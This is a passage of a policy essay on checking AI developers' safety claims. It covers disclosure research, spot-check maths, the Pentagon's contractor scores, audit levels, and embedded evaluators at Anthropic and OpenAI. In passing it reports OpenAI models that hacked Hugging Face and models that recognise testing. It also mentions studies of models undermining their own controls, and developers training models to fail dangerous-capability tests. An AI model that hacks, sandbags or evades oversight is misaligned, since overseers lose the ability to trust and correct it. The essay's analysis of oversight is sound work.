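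Some later experiments found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect or when listeners can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. In one of them, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and listeners often learned afterwards that the advice had been outside it. Real advisers, such as doctors with ties to a drug company, often believe their own biased advice. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the distinction between lying and sincere bias is useful. Deck and Tracy studied a coin-jar game in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* in which advisers cared about their reputation, and still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse.

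An AI company whose declared crawler visits a closed page is like an adviser caught outside the range, because the server log records the visit. A developer that places its model just below a danger threshold is more like the doctor. It may sincerely believe its result, and disclosing that it designed and graded the test might make its staff feel they have been open enough. This is only an analogy, because students playing for a few dollars are a poor stand-in for a company with lawyers and long-term customers.

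### The price of admitting to AI use

People who disclose that they used AI often lose other people's trust, even if they did nothing wrong. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people in total, in settings from grading to graphic design. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

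People lost trust even when the disclosure was reworded or made compulsory. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann mainly attribute it to people seeing AI-assisted work as less legitimate.

Staying silent about AI use is also risky. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that being exposed later appears to damage trust even more than disclosure does. But someone who doubts that anyone will find out may still take the chance, because disclosure is certain to reduce trust, while silence reduces it only if the AI use is discovered. Suppose disclosure would reduce investors' trust in a firm by 18% and later exposure would reduce it by 30%. The firm would then expect to lose less trust by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below 60% (18 ÷ 30).

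Academic authors may already be underreporting their use of AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites a review in which about 2.5% of medical education articles disclosed any use of AI, and a survey in which 81% of researchers had used it in their work. The two figures come from different groups, and authors usually don't have to disclose AI that only polished their language, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Authors may also forget what the software did. When Ahmetoglu and colleagues gave 31 authors a form with specific questions about their AI use, the resulting statements were more complete, and the authors felt no less comfortable about disclosing.

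Disclosing AI use may not always lower trust, and the effect may not last. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that readers want transparency even though it can lower their trust, but that not every AI disclosure created this dilemma. Disclosing AI use may also seem less suspicious as AI becomes routine.

These experiments are about people and firms that use AI, so they are only indirect evidence about companies that build it, but a similar problem seems likely there. When Anthropic disclosed that its weapons filters had been off on some platforms, it got unwelcome headlines that a rival with the same gap would have avoided by saying nothing.

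### Who gets hurt

Some readers trust statements they should doubt. The best experimental evidence comes from the coin-jar study, where estimators relied too heavily on advice even after an explicit warning. App developers who assumed that Apple had checked their labels made a similar mistake. The chemical industry's scheme may have reassured people too. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after the scheme began, an accident at one company did less harm to other chemical companies. Some of that reassurance was probably deserved, if members did have fewer accidents. There is much less evidence on how many people rely on false claims about AI safety, or what they do as a result.

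Other readers may stop believing true statements, as the theory of cheap talk predicts, but there is less direct evidence for this. Schilke and Reimann's participants rated people lower for using AI, not because earlier disclosures had proved false. Opinion polls on the chemical industry offer some indirect evidence, because people who didn't live near a plant made little distinction between companies. Under those conditions, a clean firm gains little from an honest report. However, the polls reflected anger about accidents more than disappointment with false declarations.

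Lawmakers may also accept a declaration in place of a stronger rule. Cain and Banker call this perhaps the most consequential danger of disclosure, but they don't measure it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. That doesn't prove that disclosure takes the place of stronger rules, because a government can require both. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, for example, American accounting firms had to disclose more and also separate their auditing work from consulting.

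Responsible Care is a useful test because the industry adopted it partly in anticipation of stricter regulation. If the aim was to prevent new rules, the scheme largely failed. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues cites an estimate that American laws and regulations covered 13% of the scheme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. The rules might have come sooner without the scheme, but there is no way to observe that. The evidence from trans fat is just as ambiguous. The American ban came years after the label, which may have delayed the ban or made it easier by prompting companies to find other oils.

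Illinois passed a law requiring AI audits about six months after California's AI disclosure law took effect, so California's law evidently didn't satisfy every legislature. A federal law that required only disclosure and blocked stricter state rules would be a much clearer case of displacement.

### When exposure leads to reform

A hollow declaration can still do some good, because critics can hold the company or industry to it. King and Lenox's findings embarrassed the chemical industry, which had publicly committed to keep improving. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, this research had a direct role in reforming Responsible Care. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded that the association had replaced the old codes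 and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

The reform was real, but it may not have solved the problem, since the later studies found no effect of certification on emissions or accidents. An industry may respond to criticism by adding an audit that doesn't require its members to pollute less.

Exposing gaming also requires evidence from outside the scheme. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because a separate law required both groups to report each plant's emissions of the same listed toxic chemicals. They thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers have no comparable duty to report how their models perform on a common set of safety tests.

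## How much checking does a declaration need?

Most declarations have no second record to compare them with, such as the chemical plants' emissions reports, so somebody has to arrange and pay for a check. The options range from a better form, which costs almost nothing, to an audit that keeps a team of experts busy for months.

### From a better form to a full audit

The table puts ten measures in rough order of cost.

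| Measure | Weakness it repairs | Weakness it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions and units | Vague answers and metrics the author picked | False answers |
| Expiry dates | Old declarations that look current | Authors who renew without looking |
| Public archive of past versions | Promises that change quietly | Promises that change openly |
| Named officer's signature | Statements for which nobody in particular is responsible | An officer who doesn't know the facts |
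| Duty to keep evidence | Records that are missing when an investigator arrives | Tests that nobody ran |
| Protected whistleblowers | Falsehoods visible only from inside | Errors that staff haven't noticed |
| Random spot checks | Near-certainty that nobody will look | Falsehoods the inspector can't recognise |
| Outside testing | Reliance on the company's own tests | Conduct inside the company |
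| Resident evaluators | Conduct and models that the public never sees | Whatever the company keeps from them or cuts from their report |
| Full audit | Checks that cover only one model or topic | Auditors who depend on the company they judge |

The order is approximate. A whistleblower law costs the state very little, for example, but using it can cost an employee a career.

Fixed questions take little effort to set, and most of the later measures depend on them. Without them, an auditor can offer little more than an opinion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make structured, standard claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

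For some dangers, such as models helping with virology, a regulator could already give every developer the same test, which an inspector could repeat. But a developer that knew the test problems in advance could train its model to fail them, so the regulator would have to keep some secret and replace them regularly.

An archive would have helped readers see what OpenAI had promised about robots.txt, or Anthropic in its security standard, on a given day. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers file their safety frameworks with a regulator, which would publish them all in one catalogue. Each developer would also name an officer responsible for its framework. An archive can't stop a company from openly weakening a promise, so the plan also sets minimum standards that reviews may raise but never make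 less protective of the public.

The officer's signature doesn't help if the staff who ran the tests made a mistake and sincerely reported the wrong result. A duty to keep the test records would let someone who checks them later find the mistake.

### How many declarations must an inspector check?

Under the lying condition described earlier, a firm misstates when *g* > *pL* + *c*. If inspectors choose declarations at random, the chance of detection *p* is the share they check, *s*, multiplied by the chance that they recognise a false statement when they see one, *r*. Honesty therefore pays once

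*s* ≥ (*g* − *c*) ÷ (*r* × *L*)

The developer in the earlier example gained $2 million from overstating its safeguards and spent $0.2 million on faking the supporting material, so *g* − *c* is $1.8 million. Suppose it would lose $10 million if caught. An inspector who recognises 90% of false statements has to check 1.8 ÷ (0.9 × 10), or 20% of declarations. For other inspectors and other losses, the share is:

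| Loss if caught | Inspector recognises 90% | Recognises 50% | Recognises 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 36% | Checking every declaration isn't enough |
| $36 million | 5.6% | 10% | 50% |
| $180 million | 1.1% | 2% | 10% |

An inspector who recognises one falsehood in ten has to make nine times as many checks as one who recognises nine in ten to deter lying equally well, because each check is a ninth as likely to catch a liar. Checks that cost less each can therefore cost more in total. Suppose 1,000 companies file declarations and a company caught lying loses $36 million. If a thorough inspection costs $50,000 and recognises 90% of falsehoods, 56 inspections would deter lying, for a total of $2.8 million. If a quick review costs $10,000 and recognises 10%, it would take 500 reviews, for a total of $5 million.

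Repeating a weak check helps only if the second inspector might notice something the first one missed. In the top right cell of the table, two independent reviews of every declaration would together catch 19% of falsehoods (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), just over the 18% needed. But inspectors usually miss a false safety claim because the proof is in records they can't see, and a second inspector reading the same system card won't see them either.

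Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an inspector would do better to sample claims than companies. Suppose a system card contains 50 checkable claims and the inspector picks ten at random after publication. If one claim is false, it has a 20% chance of being sampled. An inspector who recognises 90% of falsehoods would therefore catch it 18% of the time, which is exactly enough in the $10 million case. If five of the 50 claims were false, the sample would include at least one 69% of the time.

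Even constant checking wouldn't deter this developer if California's fine were its only loss.

### The Pentagon stops taking contractors' word

Since the end of 2017, the Pentagon has required American defence contractors that hold its sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements. It mostly relied on the contractors' own statements that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general examined a small sample and found that contractors didn't consistently take even basic precautions, such as using strong passwords and multifactor authentication.

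In November 2020, the Pentagon began asking contractors for a numerical compliance score. A contractor starts with 110 points, subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, and files the result in a government database. The lowest possible score is −203, and a score expires after three years. The questions and the scoring scale were now the same for every contractor, but most contractors still scored themselves.

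Some contractors scored themselves very generously. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104. Its consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142. According to the US Justice Department, MORSECORP left the 104 in the database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case in 2025. The Justice Department also alleged that Georgia Tech's research arm had reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment. The university settled for $875,000 with no finding of liability.

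The two court cases show that a common unit makes a wrong score hard to defend. Nobody could argue that −142 was a reasonable reading of 104, whereas OpenAI could defend its reading of an ambiguous sentence in its own safety framework. The cases can't show how many of the other scores were wrong, since prosecutors pick the worst examples.

The Pentagon then added outside checks through a programme called the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. The programme began to appear in contracts in November 2025, at first mainly requiring self-assessments. The Pentagon scheduled wider outside certification for November 2026. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves. Most of those that had to meet the 110 requirements will need an outside assessor every three years, and government assessors examine the most sensitive cases. A senior company official must also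 affirm each year that the company still complies.

The Pentagon estimated that outside certification would cost a small firm about $105,000 over three years, compared with about $37,000 for assessing itself. Certification would therefore cost about $35,000 a year, which is 3.5% of annual defence sales for a firm that sells $1 million and 0.07% for one that sells $50 million. The estimate leaves out the cost of meeting the requirements, because contractors were supposed to have met them already, but a firm that exaggerated its score now has to pay for that too.

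Assessors are also scarce. The Pentagon expected about 76,600 companies to need outside certification, but fewer than 100 organisations were authorised to provide it when the requirement began appearing in contracts. Even 100 organisations would each have to certify about 255 companies a year, or one every working day, to certify them all in three years. The Pentagon is phasing the rule in partly for this reason. It is too early to know whether certified contractors lose fewer secrets.

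For ordinary software, by contrast, the US government has dropped a plan to check suppliers' declarations, and then the government-wide requirement to make them. A 2022 policy told federal agencies to buy only from suppliers that attested to secure development practices, and a form introduced in 2024 required the signature of the chief executive or a delegate. In January 2025 President Biden ordered that suppliers send evidence with the form and that the government's cybersecurity agency check it. President Trump cancelled those additions in June, before they had taken effect. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the compulsory attestation, calling the process unproven and burdensome, and left each agency to decide what to ask for.

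The description "unproven" was fair, but partly because the government had cancelled the step that might have supplied the proof. The same thing happened with the hospital software labels. When nobody checks a declaration, its supporters have no record of the falsehoods the declaration exposed or prevented, while any company that dislikes the paperwork can describe its cost in detail.

### What an AI audit would cover

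Assessors have no list of 110 requirements to check an AI developer against. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed audits of frontier developers, in which outside experts would use non-public information to verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover the whole company, including models that only staff use, how it protects its data and how managers make safety decisions. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company had picked.

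Readers also need to know how hard the auditors looked, so the proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL):

- AAL-1 was the best that existed when they wrote. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. They recommend this as a minimum for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 means more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
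- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take still less for granted. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had materially deceived them.

Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. So even a company that passes an AAL-2 audit might have deceived its auditors about something important, and a reader who sees only the word "audited" could easily miss that.

Audits also go out of date. A developer can change a model or a filter within days, as the gap in Anthropic's weapons filters showed, but the certificate will stay the same. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding and cancelling it automatically when a condition no longer holds. Periodic deep reviews would cover slow-moving matters such as safety culture, and automated monitoring would check for changes in the product.

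Contributors to the proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to do the checking. This potential conflict of interest is a reason to read the proposal with some care, though people who know how to test frontier models are likely to work for such groups.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this comes too late. The danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model, and some models can tell that they are being tested. Apollo points out that no test of a final version could have caught the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

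In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host resident evaluators, and on 15 October it announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company prefers to show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish reasoned conclusions. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

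Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can remove non-public information. METR may say that Anthropic has removed something and whether its findings depended on it. For its assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers could therefore see how much was missing, which they can rarely do with a developer's own summary, but they still had to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence.

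METR's work was small for a company of Anthropic's size. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This was still enough to uncover the gap, described earlier, between the company's private and public accounts of its research speed.

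OpenAI's Sam Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The published terms are much narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's.

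Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December to study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and examine some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and cheating. OpenAI can request cuts to their report. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce asks for, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

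The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found early signs of another incident like the Hugging Face hack in one of those models, it couldn't tell the public. It would give the full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee could act on them, though nobody outside would know whether it had.

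Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six people worked inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether training encourages this. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the limits on its work.

The limits on talking to staff may be the most damaging. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI told NPR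 that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it plainly falls short of what Altman promised. Altman's September pledge was an unenforceable declaration of intent, but it was specific enough for critics to measure the programme against it, and they did so within days.

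### When an employee is the check

An employee who ran a safety test can recognise a false account of it without an inspector's skill. In the spot-check formula, *r* is close to 100% for that person, and the state pays nothing until somebody comes forward. The MORSECORP case began with a whistleblower, who received $851,000 of the settlement under a law that rewards people who expose false claims against the federal government.

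SB 53 offers no such reward, and its whistleblower protection is narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had asked for. The final law protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who noticed that Anthropic's weapons filters were off would probably not have qualified, and neither would a salesperson who heard about it.

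The law also covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to fix the problem. The employee must have good reason to think that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, which may be the most useful part of the law because many concerns are too uncertain to take to a prosecutor. Other employment laws may protect some of the people SB 53 leaves out, but an engineer who depends on their salary may not want to test that in court.

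SB 53's list of people to tell doesn't include outside evaluators, and this soon looked like an important gap. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

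The messages that could settle the matter are private, so outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what information staff share outside the company, especially as METR also works inside Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. But the dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI's account is fully accurate. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. An OpenAI employee who wants to correct an evaluator's mistake now has to work out which conversations the company would consider a breach of trust.

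### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

An auditor who needs the company's permission to stay has a reason to be lenient. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has at any time.

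METR's later reports weaken part of this criticism, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on a question that mattered to the company's share sale. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and free use of their models. But Gyges is right that the arrangement depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Anthropic compared resident evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, though unlike a bank, Anthropic can ask its evaluators to leave.

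Other auditors do take money from the companies they audit. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Illinois will also let developers choose and pay their own auditors.

Good experimental evidence shows that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested an alternative. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditor, a central fund paid a fixed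 fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and those factories then cut their pollution. The same payment scheme could also be used for AI audits, although a model's ability to help with a weapon is much harder to measure twice than smoke from a chimney.

ARI would introduce assigned auditors gradually. At first, government examiners would do all the auditing, because ARI sees no healthy market of private verifiers today. Later, the government and a private verifier chosen by the developer would both audit each developer in every area of risk. In the last phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, so a lenient report from the first could be compared with a second opinion. In every phase, verifiers could check whether a company had followed its framework, but only the government would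 decide whether the framework was strong enough.

This demands a lot of the government. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list what an agency needs before it can use developers' safety information: enough security to protect it, the technical skill to understand it, the legal power and resources to respond, and independence. They call this combination a new "muscle" for governments. An agency with weak security could make matters worse, because a hacker could steal several companies' secrets from one place.

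Money is a smaller obstacle for frontier developers than for small defence contractors. Ten specialists at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which is 1% of revenue for the smallest company classed as large under SB 53 and 0.05% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. Finding the specialists is harder, because developers already rely on the same few groups. METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and SecureBio has tested models for both. If a law required every developer to hire an auditor next year, these groups would have less time for each one, or companies would hire firms that can produce an audit report but have never tested a frontier model.
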